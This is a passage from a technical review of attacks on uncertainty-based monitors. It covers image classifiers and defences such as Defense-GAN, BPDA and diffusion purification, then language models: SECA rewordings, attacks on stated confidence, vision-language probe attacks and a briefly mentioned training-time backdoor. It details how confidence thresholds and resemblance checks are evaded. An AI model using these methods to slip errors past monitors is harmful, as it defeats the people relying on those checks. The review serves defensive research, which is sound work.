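Obadinma and colleagues tested three existing detectors of adversarial images on these attacks. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each detector rated an attacked CIFAR-100 image as more suspicious than an unattacked one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | Label flip, queries | Overconfidence, queries | Label flip, gradients | Overconfidence, gradients |
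|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 90.1 | 63.9 | 93.7 | 88.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.8 | 78.1 | 99.3 | 96.7 |
| SpectralDefense | 100 | 52.3 | 100 | 94.2 |

The detectors were much less useful against the query-based overconfidence attack but still flagged most images from the gradient-based one. Neither attack was designed to evade them. The changes to the images may also have been larger than ACE's, since Obadinma and colleagues describe 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, as a low level of noise.

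### Adversarial training as a defence

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data, usually with their correct labels, and is the standard defence against label-flipping attacks. Researchers disagree about whether it also protects uncertainty estimates, though their measurements conflict less than their conclusions. Galil and El-Yaniv found no significant gain in robustness to ACE. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, concluded that adversarially trained models need no special defence against uncertainty attacks.

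Galil and El-Yaniv tested one EfficientNetB0 trained with AdvProp, a method that uses adversarial images to improve ordinary recognition. The training helped against weaker attacks. When the attacker had full access and used ε = 0.0005, the area under the risk-coverage curve was 145, compared with 292 for the ordinary network. When the attacker saw only labels and used ε = 0.005, it was 127 compared with 185. With full access and ε = 0.005, the protection disappeared, and the area was 570 compared with 553. The training therefore helped most against small changes, which conflicts with Galil and El-Yaniv's suggestion that adversarial training concentrates on changes large enough to cross the decision boundary rather than the smaller ones that ACE uses.

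Ledda and colleagues tested 23 models from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attack. They allowed changes of up to 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. For each image, they measured the "uncertainty span", the difference between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker could produce.

They also offered a theoretical reason to expect protection. Suppose that an input with two possible classes belongs to class A with probability z, and that an attacker can shift the model's output by β. Ordinary training leads to an output of z, but adversarial training leads to

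α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.95 and β = 0.2, the model reports 0.77 instead of 0.95. Adversarial training thus makes models underconfident, so an attacker has to raise their confidence further to reach any given level. In the experiments, 10 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and 4 of the 8 ImageNet models were still not overconfident on average after an overconfidence attack.

This protects a monitor only if the threshold stays the same. A designer who wants 80% coverage from an underconfident model has to set a lower threshold, which an attacker can reach with a smaller increase in confidence. Models whose uncertainty hardly varies also score well on the uncertainty span. A model with the same entropy for every input would have a span of zero but would be useless to a monitor. A ResNet-18 whose confidence averaged 39 percentage points below its accuracy had one of the narrowest spans. All 23 models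 were adversarially trained, so comparing them doesn't show how much the training narrowed the span.

Ledda and colleagues measured how far an attack moves each score, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv measured whether wrong answers end up ranked above right ones. Adversarial training may limit how far the scores move without preserving their order, because a small movement can reverse the order of two scores that start close together.

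Obadinma and colleagues found some support for adversarial training as a defence. Under their maximum miscalibration attack, ordinary adversarial training reduced a ResNet-50's calibration error from 0.61 to 0.43 on CIFAR-100, and from 0.42 to 0.16 on a set of German traffic signs. It also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 88% to 79%. Galil and El-Yaniv had suggested that training on ACE might work better. Obadinma and colleagues instead trained on their own calibration attacks, and the errors were higher than with ordinary adversarial training, at 0.50 on CIFAR-100 and 0.32 on the traffic signs.

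Their most successful defence, compression scaling, reduced the two errors to 0.22 and 0.10 by moving low confidence scores into a higher and narrower range. But it would probably not help a monitor, because the new scores appear to be in the same order as the old ones. If so, any threshold on the new scores would accept the same inputs as some threshold on the old ones.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) tests ranking directly by comparing adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as parts of a monitor. Higher accuracy under attack did not reliably bring a better ranking. For three strong methods on CIFAR-10, a monitor limited to a selective risk of 5% could accept only 18% to 26% of attacked images. The paper's own method trains the network to keep both its prediction and the strength of its evidence stable under attack. This improved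 both accuracy and ranking, but the benchmark's attacks aim to change the label, so the method's resistance to ACE is unknown. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* gives reason for caution, because its adversarially trained model resisted standard attacks but did worse when an attack targeted entropy.

### Tests on newer kinds of model

Most of these experiments used older image classifiers, but the weakness also appears in newer systems. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes an attack on four models that take images and text, and like ACE, it leaves the answers unchanged. The experiment covered three benchmarks and seven ways of reading confidence from a model's internal state.

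Before the attack, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in 72% to 83% of comparisons (the median across the seven confidence measures). Under the worst-case attack, the median was 9% or less for every combination of model and benchmark. Changing how a monitor measures the model's confidence is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. However, these percentages, like the area under the risk-coverage curve, describe ranking and don't show how many mistakes would pass a fixed threshold.

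The same paper describes a version that needs no true labels. It treats the model's original confidence as a guide to which answers are right, then lowers the high scores and raises the low ones. The better the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the more closely this guide matches the true labels. A model whose confidence suits a monitor in ordinary use therefore also gives an attacker better information about which answers to target.

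*The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends calibration attacks to graph neural networks, which work on data such as links between documents. Attacks have also been tested on CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), label-flipping attacks that changed each pixel by at most one grey level lowered both CLIP's accuracy and its uncertainty on most of 16 datasets.

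## Monitors that also check whether an input resembles the training data

An attacker can leave the data manifold unless the defender's system prevents it. In the on-manifold experiments described so far, the researchers imposed that restriction on their own attacks. A real system has to enforce it, for example by adding a second test to the uncertainty threshold:

accept x only if u(x) ≤ τ and s(x) ≤ η

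Here u(x) is the model's uncertainty about the input x, and s(x) measures how little x resembles the training data. A designer might base s on the density a generative model assigns to x, a decoder's error in reconstructing x, or the distance from x to the nearest training examples. An early detector by Feinman and colleagues combined dropout uncertainty and density into one score. Separate thresholds on u and s are stricter, because low uncertainty can't make up for an input being unlike the training data. They also reduce coverage. If each test alone would reject 5% of ordinary inputs, the combined monitor rejects between 5% and 10%.

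### Confidence far from the data

The second test is needed because models can be confident about inputs unlike their training data. In *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that ordinary ReLU networks tend to behave this way. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line. An input that keeps moving away from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the fastest-rising logit and the others grows without limit, so the softmax probability of that class approaches 1.

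A network with one input x and one hidden unit is enough to show this. Suppose that the training examples of class A lie near x = 1 and those of class B near x = 2, and that B's logit exceeds A's by

g(x) = −2 + 4 · max(0, x − 1)

The network predicts A with a confidence of 0.88 at x = 1, and B with the same confidence at x = 2. Beyond the data, its confidence in B rises to 0.998 at x = 3 and is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ below 1 at x = 10. A monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would therefore reject the typical examples of both classes and accept every input above about 2.05. Below x = 1, B's lead over A stays at −2, so the confidence stays at 0.88. This is the exceptional case, in which no class's logit rises faster than the others.

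Images limit this effect because no pixel can be brighter than white. The theorem applies to inputs that grow without bound, and it doesn't determine how confident a network becomes within the permitted range of pixel values.

### How much a confidence threshold lets in

Salvatore and colleagues measured confidence within that range. They define a class's "perceptual manifold" as the set of all inputs to which a network gives that class a probability above 0.9. A monitor with a confidence threshold of 0.9 accepts exactly the inputs in these sets, so their extent shows how much of the input space the monitor lets through.

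Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio, computed from the variances λ of a sample of images along its principal directions:

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was close to the full 3,072. At higher resolution, the images that a standard ResNet-50 assigned to an ImageNet class at a confidence threshold of 0.8 varied in over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of a class. For CLIP, the researchers collected images that matched a given phrase unusually well. A string of random letters gave as high a dimension as "a photo of a bedroom", and both sets of images looked like noise.

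Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a perceptual manifold fills nearly all of image space. It can't fill nearly all of the volume, because two classes can't both have a probability above 0.9, so the manifolds for different classes never overlap. The sampling method may also inflate the measured dimension. Each search started from new random noise, which already varies in every direction. If a small change was enough to make the network confident, the resulting images kept nearly all of that variation. The safer conclusion is that almost every noise image has a confidently classified image nearby, which is still a serious problem for a monitor.

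Across 18 networks of varying robustness on CIFAR-10, the dimension fell as accuracy under attack rose, while the search found its nearest confident images farther from random noise. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250, compared with about 10 for real images. A few of their confident images were recognisable, but only in the classes with the lowest dimensions, such as a deer class with a ratio of 80. A network that classified 43% of attacked images correctly still had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, and its confident images were unrecognisable.

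Part of this trend may come from using the same threshold for every network. Robust networks give correctly classified test images a confidence of only about 60% to 70%, so a threshold of 0.9 is much stricter for them than for standard networks. With a threshold low enough for useful coverage, the monitor would accept a larger set than the one Salvatore and colleagues measured.

### Making unfamiliar images look familiar

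A test of whether an input resembles the training data can easily recognise noise. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, instead started from meaningful images. They showed pictures of letters to models trained on MNIST digits, and photographs of house numbers to models trained on CIFAR-10. None of these images belongs to any of the model's classes, so every answer that a monitor accepts is an error.

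Their attack, like Ledda and colleagues' stabilizing attack, raises the probability of whichever class the model already favours. On a scale from 0 to 1, it could change each pixel value by at most 0.1 in images of letters and 0.016, or about four grey levels, in images of house numbers.

The researchers attacked deep ensembles and three methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. DUQ compares an image's internal features with a learned centre for each class. DUE and SNGP put a Gaussian process on top of a network. They constrain the network's layers so that its features preserve information about the distance between inputs. The table gives the percentage of images that each model rejected at a confidence threshold of 0.9.

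| Method | Letters, no attack | Letters, attacked | House numbers, no attack | House numbers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 44 | 26 | 53 | 43 |
| Deep ensemble, mild adversarial training | 60 | 44 | 93 | 65 |
| Deep ensemble, stronger adversarial training | 65 | 52 | 98 | 90 |
| DUQ | 98 | 78 | 100 | 72 |
| DUE | 69 | 1 | 95 | 81 |
| SNGP | 80 | 17 | 90 | 2 |

The ordinary ensemble accepted more than half of the letters even before the attack. SNGP rejected most unfamiliar images before the attack but almost none of the attacked house numbers. No method did well on both datasets. DUQ's better results disappeared at a larger limit of 0.063 (16 grey levels), where it rejected only 4% of the house numbers.

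The ensembles' smaller losses are weak evidence that they resist attack, because Zeng and colleagues attacked them with a single step and the other methods with ten. At the largest limit, the ordinary ensemble rejected more house numbers under attack than without one (76%), probably because the single large step overshot the region where the ensemble is confident. The researchers tested only unfamiliar images, so the table also doesn't show how many familiar images the methods with better rejection rates would reject.

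DUQ might have done better if Zeng and colleagues had applied the threshold to its unscaled scores. These scores measure how close an image is to each class centre, so an image far from every centre gets low scores for all the classes. Zeng and colleagues first rescaled the scores to add up to one, so an image far from every centre could still get a high score if it was much closer to one centre than to the rest. A combined monitor would keep the unscaled closeness as its second test.

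An image of a house number altered by four grey levels still looks like a house number, so a separate test of whether inputs resemble CIFAR-10 has a good chance of rejecting it. But Zeng and colleagues' attacker only had to manipulate one score, and an attacker who knows about the second test will try to pass both.

### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, tried to enforce the manifold more directly, by replacing every input with the nearest image that a generative model can produce. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to turn short lists of random numbers into images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The set of all images the generator can produce is called its range. To classify an image x, the system works as follows:

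1. Pick ten random latent positions.
2. From each, take 200 gradient steps that reduce ‖G(z) − x‖², where G(z) is the generator's image for position z.
3. Keep the closest result and give it to the classifier in place of x.

If the generator cannot produce the attacker's change, this step should remove it. In tests on MNIST, the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced one classifier's accuracy from 99.7% to 14.1%, but with Defense-GAN the accuracy under attack was 98.9%. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under an FGSM attack was 10.2% without Defense-GAN and 87.9% with it.

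The remaining distance between x and its reconstruction can also serve as s(x). Samangouei and colleagues flagged an image as attacked when this distance exceeded a threshold. The test worked well for large changes, but small changes were hard to detect without many false alarms. More gradient steps improved the reconstruction of ordinary images, but beyond a certain point they also reproduced part of the attacker's change and lowered accuracy under attack.

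Samangouei and colleagues expected attackers to have trouble computing gradients through 200 steps of optimisation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that this kind of difficulty is poor protection. Their method, BPDA, runs the real defence on the image but computes the gradient as if the defence had applied a simpler function. For a projection, the simplest choice is the identity function, which returns the image unchanged.

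The range of Defense-GAN's generator contains images that look like one digit but that the classifier labels as another. A perfect projection onto that range would leave such an image unchanged, and the classifier would mislabel it. Defense-GAN's projection is imperfect, and it changed many of these images slightly, into ones the classifier labeled correctly. This inaccuracy partly protected the system, and the BPDA attack succeeded on only 45% of images.

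### Searching inside the generator's range

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues closed most of this gap in a 2019 revision of their 2017 paper, *The Robust Manifold Defense*. They began with a monitor called Invert and Classify, which projects the input onto the generator's range, rejects the input if the distance is η or more, and otherwise classifies the projection. It uses the same resemblance test as the combined monitor above but has no uncertainty test.

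To bound what an attacker could achieve against this monitor, they searched for two latent positions, z and z′, whose images are close together but get very different outputs from the classifier. If a real image and its altered copy are at most ε apart, and each is within η of its projection, then the two projections are at most 2η + ε apart. If no pair within that distance got different labels, no attack of size ε that passes the test could change the answer, but the search found many pairs that did.

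On CelebA, with a classifier that labels faces male or female, 93% of the pairs met the distance limit, and the classifier gave the two faces different labels in 57% of those. The faces often combined features of both classes, so many of them may have been borderline cases. None of the pairs fooled the complete system, again because the projection was inexact.

An attack on Defense-GAN has to start from a given digit. Jalal and colleagues searched for a latent position whose image stays within a fixed distance of that digit and gives a wrong class the largest possible lead. They averaged this lead over 100 small random shifts of the image, so that the error would persist even if the projection was inexact. Accuracy fell to 3% with Athalye and colleagues' settings and to 5% with Defense-GAN's original settings.

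The limit as stated allows a Euclidean distance of about 4, which is generous compared with the 1.5 and 2.5 used in the paper's tests of robust classifiers. Some of the altered digits may therefore have become ambiguous, but probably too few to explain an accuracy of 3%.

A reconstruction test would be of little use against this attack. The generator produces each altered digit, so an exact projection would reproduce it with no error, while real digits always leave some error. The test could easily rate the attacker's images as more ordinary than real ones. It is less clear whether an uncertainty test would catch them. The search favours a large lead for the wrong class, and therefore high confidence, but Jalal and colleagues report only accuracy.

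The same search can improve the classifier. Jalal and colleagues alternated ordinary adversarial training on MNIST with training on pairs that the search found in the generator's range. Accuracy under PGD attacks with a perturbation limit of 1.5 rose from 89.9% to 96.3%. On CelebA, retraining cut the share of pairs with different labels from 57% to 22%, and the classifier became less confident about faces that combined features of both classes. An uncertainty monitor would reject more of these faces after retraining, so the generator seems more useful for training the classifier than for filtering its inputs.

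### Checks based on density and distance

A density test fails against an attacker in much the same way. The PixelDefend defence assumes that adversarial images lie where density is low. It uses a generative model to assign a probability to every image, and looks for a more probable image close to the input. Its developers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 grey levels. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% using BPDA.

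High density is also a poor sign that an input is typical. A standard normal distribution in 500 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, more than 10¹⁰⁸ times the density at a typical point, yet a random draw practically never lands near the origin. A monitor that only required a minimum density would accept an input at the origin. A designer could also reject inputs with unusually high density, but an attacker can aim for a density between the two limits.

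Local intrinsic dimensionality is a detector that uses an input's distances to its neighbours. It caught most label-flipping attacks in Obadinma and colleagues' tests, but Athalye and colleagues found that it missed high-confidence adversarial images, even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. Its success may depend on how far the attack continues past the decision boundary. Missing high-confidence images is a serious weakness in a combined monitor, because the uncertainty test already rejects images near the boundary and the detector is needed to catch the confident ones.

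### Purification with diffusion models

Newer defences replace the GAN with a diffusion model. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds random noise to the input, uses the model to remove it step by step, and passes only the result to the classifier. The noise masks the attacker's change, and the denoising moves the image towards regions of high density.

Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) explain in *NADD* why the amount of noise is hard to choose. Part of the attack survives if there is little noise, while a lot of noise makes attacked and unattacked images indistinguishable. But heavy noise also hides what the image showed, and the model may turn it into a clean image of another class. NADD uses more noise than earlier methods and steers the result into a ring around the input, close enough to keep its content but not so close that the attack returns. On ImageNet, its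 accuracy was 44.23% under a standard set of strong attacks with changes of up to 4 grey levels, about two percentage points above the previous best.

Purification can make attacks harder for an uncertainty monitor to detect. If the diffusion model turns an attacked dog into a clean picture of a cat, high confidence in the label "cat" is justified. The purified image lies close to the training data, so it would pass a resemblance test too. The monitor has to compare the purified image with the input it came from, and even that comparison may be hard to interpret, because purification also changes images in other ways. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that purification rarely restores the original image and more often smooths or redirects the attacker's change.

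Early tests overstated the protection because they relied on approximate gradients. Computing an exact gradient through dozens of denoising steps needs more memory than researchers usually had. *ADBM* (2024) judged the existing adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient and computed the full gradient by storing only some intermediate results and recalculating the rest. Nguyen and colleagues also note that the adjoint method, a common approximation, can exaggerate a defence's accuracy.

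*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how much the choice of gradient matters. An attack that used an approximate gradient did no better than random noise. A second attack left only 28.1% of the initially correct answers correct, or about 20% accuracy overall. It ran for two days on two powerful graphics processors, each handling 16 images per day, so the result is based on only about 64 images. That much computing time would discourage someone attacking thousands of images, but not someone who needed only one.

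These tests limited how much each pixel could change. DiffBreak, an attack by Kassis and colleagues (2025), makes smooth changes that stay closer to the statistics of natural images, guided by a measure of how similar two images look to people. These changes don't look like the noise that the denoiser removes. According to *TARO* (2026), DiffBreak reduced two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Two newer purifiers, including the one *TARO* proposes, remained substantially more robust. An attack designed for an older purifier also transferred poorly to *TARO*'s.

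An attacker can also use the defender's own diffusion model. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes attacks that steer the model towards a misclassified image during generation. The same model then has difficulty removing the effect because the image already resembles its output, just as Defense-GAN did not need to change an image already in its generator's range. The paper proposes blurring the image first, and reports good results even against adaptive attacks. But the improvement relies partly on operations that block the attacker's gradients, and BPDA circumvents that kind of protection. *Shared Vulnerabilities* found that BPDA works well against simple filters, because their output stays close to their input, but much less well against diffusion purifiers, which change even unattacked images considerably.

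### The region a combined monitor accepts

A resemblance test makes an attack harder by ruling out the confident errors that are easiest to cause. It can reject the noise images that Salvatore and colleagues collected, and the inputs in Hein and colleagues' argument, which lie far from the training data. It should also reject most letters shown to a digit classifier, unless the attacker has altered them to pass this test as well.

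The region that remains is wider than the data manifold. For high coverage, η must be large enough to admit nearly all real images, including those the generator reproduces badly, and an attacker can use the same allowance in any direction. Jalal and colleagues point out that a worse generator requires a larger η. If a generator is typically off by 5 grey levels on each colour value of a CIFAR-10 photograph, η must be at least about 1.1 in Euclidean distance. This also admits an attack that shifts every colour value by 5 levels, so a tolerance chosen for ordinary photographs can admit many norm-bounded attacks.

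A better generator would allow a smaller η, but an attacker with access to it could also search realistic inputs more effectively. Even a perfect generator would not remove the classifier's errors on the manifold. A stricter threshold might exclude unusual photographs such as those in ImageNet-A, but rejecting these real inputs reduces coverage. If a photograph closely resembles the training data and the model misclassifies it with high confidence, any pair of thresholds loose enough to accept ordinary photographs will accept it too.

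## Language models: confidence shifted by ordinary-looking text

People word the same question in many ways, so a reworded question would rarely fail a test of whether it resembles real questions, whereas an altered photograph may fail the equivalent test for images. Several experiments show that rewording a question can make a language model's answer wrong. Far fewer measure whether rewording can raise the model's confidence in a wrong answer enough that a monitor would accept it.

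### Reading uncertainty from a language model

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" is a confidence score for option B, much like a softmax value for an image class. Longer answers are harder to score. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, and much of the remaining 0.65 may belong to other wordings of the same answer.

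A model can also state its confidence in words if the prompt asks for a percentage after the answer. This works even when the company selling access to the model does not reveal its token probabilities. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) gives examples of uses of stated confidence, including a tool that helps on-call engineers decide whether to accept a model's diagnosis of a cloud-service fault.

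Another method is to ask the same question several times and see how far the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024, groups the answers by meaning before measuring their spread. Suppose a model gives these five answers when asked for the capital of Australia: "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Canberra, in the ACT" and "Sydney". As five different strings, they have an entropy of 2.32 bits. Grouped by meaning, four answers agree and one does not, so the semantic entropy is

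−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits

If all five answers had been "Sydney", it would have been zero.

A monitor might accept answers with a token probability or stated confidence above 90% and pass the rest to a person. A monitor that uses semantic entropy might sample five answers, accept only if they all agree, and abstain otherwise. Making all five samples agree on a wrong answer is harder than changing the model's answer. If the model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, five independent samples will all contain it only 8% of the time. If the attacker raises that 60% to 90%, all five will contain it 59% of the time.

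### What "on the manifold" means for text

An image attack can change a pixel by one grey level, but text has no such small steps, and changing a single digit can change the right answer. Researchers therefore check whether an altered text reads fluently, has a high probability under a language model, and means the same as the original. A text can pass one of these tests and fail another. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" with the same question about 24 = 3p. Both are fluent and should be about equally probable, but they have different answers. The table adds two made-up rewordings of the original question.

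| Altered question | Fluent | Likely under a language model | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the value of p in 24 = 3p? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wat is teh vlaue of p in 24 = 2p? | No | No | Yes |
| If p, doubled, makes two dozen, what is p? | Yes | Less than the original | Yes |

Fluency and likelihood relate to whether a text lies on the data manifold. Preserving the text's meaning keeps the right answer the same, just as preserving the true label does for an image. Even the misspelt question is within the support of real data, because people make typing errors, but it lies in a region of lower density.

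Meaning is the hardest of the three to check. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, require each question to imply the other, as judged by a language model. This check is too slow for searches that try thousands of candidates, so during those searches they compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each sentence's content. But Liang and colleagues point out that a similarity score can easily miss the difference between 2p and 3p.

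Liang and colleagues also used a language model to check whether rewordings kept the original meaning, and they compared its judgements with those of two people. The model accepted every rewording that the people accepted, but one person rejected 23% of the rewordings the model accepted, and the other rejected 32%. Some of the rewordings in their attack may therefore have changed the question. The attack's perfect score for preserving meaning does not rule this out, because the same model filtered the rewordings and scored the result.

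### Rewordings that produce wrong answers

Liang and colleagues started from 347 multiple-choice exam questions that all their target models answered correctly. For each question, they picked the wrong option that the target model considered most likely, then searched for a rewording that made it more likely:

1. One language model proposes several rewordings of the current question.
2. The search keeps those that raise the target model's probability of the chosen wrong option.
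3. A second language model rejects any that change the meaning.
4. The search repeats these steps from the best survivors.

An attack counted as successful if at least one of 30 tries produced a wrong option followed by a false or misleading explanation. The table gives success rates in per cent, including those for GCG, which inserts nonsensical strings.

| Target model | Original question | SECA rewording | GCG |
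|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48.2 | 80.3 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5 | 81.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2 | 36.9 | 0.6 |

The realistic attack was far more effective than the unrealistic one, GCG, which did worse than leaving the question unchanged. Liang and colleagues explain that GCG's initial nonsense text made the chosen wrong option so unlikely that the search never overcame this. Successful rewordings tended to be longer than the original questions and to use more varied words.

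SECA raises the probability of a wrong answer, so it comes close to an overconfidence attack, but its success rates don't measure how confident the models became. A model that picks the wrong option 5% of the time has about a 79% chance of picking it at least once in 30 independent tries. A monitor that required a probability of 0.9, or five matching answers, would stop nearly all such errors.

Sharma and colleagues attacked systems that answer from supplied documents. Rewording only the question made the answers less faithful to the documents, by up to 50% for GPT-5-mini. Two of their methods steered the model towards the reply "Unable to answer". That reply makes the system less useful, but it does not get a confident error past a monitor.

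### Attacks on stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu directly attacked the confidence that models state in their answers. They used 200 questions each from medical entrance exams, a test of common misconceptions, and a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. They ran most tests on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 and repeated some on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. All four models date from 2024 or earlier. They measured stated confidence in four ways, ranging from asking for only an answer and a percentage to averaging over three step-by-step attempts.

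Every attack searched for changes that lowered the stated confidence. Some replaced words with synonyms, some introduced typing errors, and one replaced, swapped or deleted words at random. Across both main models, synonyms lowered average confidence by 5.8 percentage points and changed 22% of the right answers. The random word changes lowered it by 7.6 points and changed 42% of the right answers and 74% of the wrong ones. On the two larger models, average confidence fell by between 4 and 7 points. Obadinma and Zhu used only embedding similarity to check that the questions kept their meaning, so some of these answers may have changed because the meaning of the question changed.

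They also tried a jailbreak-style attack, which uses an automated search to find a short string of words to add to the instructions before every question. In one setting the attack lowered average confidence by 29.5 points, but in many others it had little effect.

The changed answers are more worrying than the drops in confidence, because lower confidence does not in itself let errors past a monitor, and many answers changed without it. When GPT-3.5 gave only an answer and a percentage on the misconception questions, random word changes altered 21.6% of its right answers and an even larger share of its wrong ones, but its confidence fell on only 9% of the questions. Confidence therefore did not fall on more than half of the questions where the answer changed, and average confidence was still 93.4%. A monitor would probably have accepted many of the new errors, even though the attack was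 designed to lower confidence.

Attacks that don't target confidence can be easier to catch. Obadinma and Zhu also tested film reviews that other researchers had altered so that models would misjudge whether the reviews were positive. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 86.3%, while its average stated confidence fell from 92.7% to 90.4%. If its confidence in the remaining right answers did not change, its confidence in the wrong ones averaged about 76%, so a 90% confidence threshold would have stopped many of them.

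Stated confidence is also a poor test of whether a question makes sense. Obadinma and Zhu deleted words from questions one at a time, starting with the words that affected confidence most. The answers changed more often as more words were removed, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even when most of the question was gone.

### When stated confidence rose

Obadinma and Zhu did not study attacks that raise confidence. They expected such attacks to have less effect because models already report high confidence. That leaves little room for average confidence to rise, but an attacker only needs to raise confidence on wrong answers that are still below the monitor's threshold.

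A few of their other results do show rises in confidence. As a defence, they had another model rephrase each question before Llama-3-8B answered it. On the yes-or-no questions, this raised Llama's average stated confidence by 24.8 points when it gave only an answer and a percentage. Its confidence in this setting was already unusually low, at about 43% in the main experiments. On the other two sets of questions, the defence changed its confidence by less than two points. So an ordinary paraphrase can sometimes raise confidence a great deal, although nobody chose these paraphrases for that purpose.

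In another test, adding a phrase expressing complete certainty to the user's question raised GPT-3.5's average confidence by 28.3 points, to 97.4%, when the prompt made it rate each step of its reasoning. For that average, at least 74% of its answers, right or wrong, must have had a stated confidence of 90% or more. The same phrase in the operator's instructions raised the average by only 1.2 points. A monitor's designer could remove remarks about confidence from users' questions, but that would not stop rewording that affects confidence less explicitly.

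These averages all combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show how many errors would newly pass a threshold, or how often the rise in confidence was warranted because the new wording made the question clearer.

### The same answer with different confidence

Models that take both images and text provide more direct evidence. The attack in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* alters the image without changing a single character of the model's answer, and it can reverse the ranking of right and wrong answers by confidence. The researchers also tested a fixed-threshold monitor that combined several confidence scores, including some from probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. On unaltered images, the monitor accepted 10% of wrong answers. Under attack, it accepted up to 84.8%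 of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. In that worst case, about 86% of all wrong answers would pass, assuming the monitor still accepted the original 10%.

An unchanged answer means only that the same token stayed the most probable at each step, so the probabilities of the other tokens and the internal activations can still shift. The researchers repeated the attack with a tight limit on how far the whole next-token distribution could move. For one probe, 62% of the effect remained on average. Confidence read from activations can therefore change without a change in the answer, and apparently without large changes in the next-token probabilities.

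Training the probes to resist the attack made them less informative on unaltered images. In one example, a lightly trained probe gave a right answer the higher score in 86.5% of comparisons on unaltered images but only 6.1% under attack. With stronger training, these figures were 62.9% and 38.5%. A separate model that judged the answers fell only from 66% to 57% under attack when the attacker had no access to it, but fell to 29% when the attacker could use its gradients.

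These attacks change each colour value by up to 8 grey levels and do not require the image to stay on the data manifold. Some changes are visible on close inspection. The attacker also needs gradient access to the answering model. Strong JPEG compression reduced the range over which the attack could move the scores by between a quarter and two-thirds. The researchers did not attack semantic entropy or similar measures that compare several sampled answers, and they did not change the text of the question. Rewording the question might move confidence much less.

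*Uncertainty is Fragile* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) concerns a different threat, which the vision-language paper describes as a backdoor planted during training that manipulates the model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers. Because the attacker tampers with the model itself, checking whether inputs look realistic does not address the underlying problem.

### Confident errors on ordinary questions

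An attacker may not need to reword anything if a model is already confident in some of its mistakes. Obadinma and Zhu found that the models, especially GPT-3.5, rarely stated a confidence below 50%. When the prompt asked GPT-4o for only an answer and a percentage, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 10 to 26 percentage points, depending on the question set. Someone with a list of questions and the correct answers could select the ones the model gets confidently wrong, much as Hendrycks and colleagues selected misclassified photographs.

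Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute many plausible false answers to training and tests that reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a 20% chance of being right raises the expected score. If the test deducted three points for a wrong answer, answering would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising uncertainty in their scoring. This might make models abstain more when their confidence is low, but it would help less with mistakes made with complete confidence.

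### Testing and training across rewordings

Little research has measured attacks that use rewording to raise confidence in a wrong answer, whether against semantic entropy or probes. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) tests a related measure of uncertainty about meaning under ordinary paraphrase. The estimate stayed within a preset margin in at least 93.8% of cases, but presenting the same evidence in a different order could move it, which an attacker might exploit. The choice of measure also matters. In the same paper, the entropy of the raw probabilities for a set of candidate words had almost no correlation with the true uncertainty, while a calibrated version had a correlation of 0.74.

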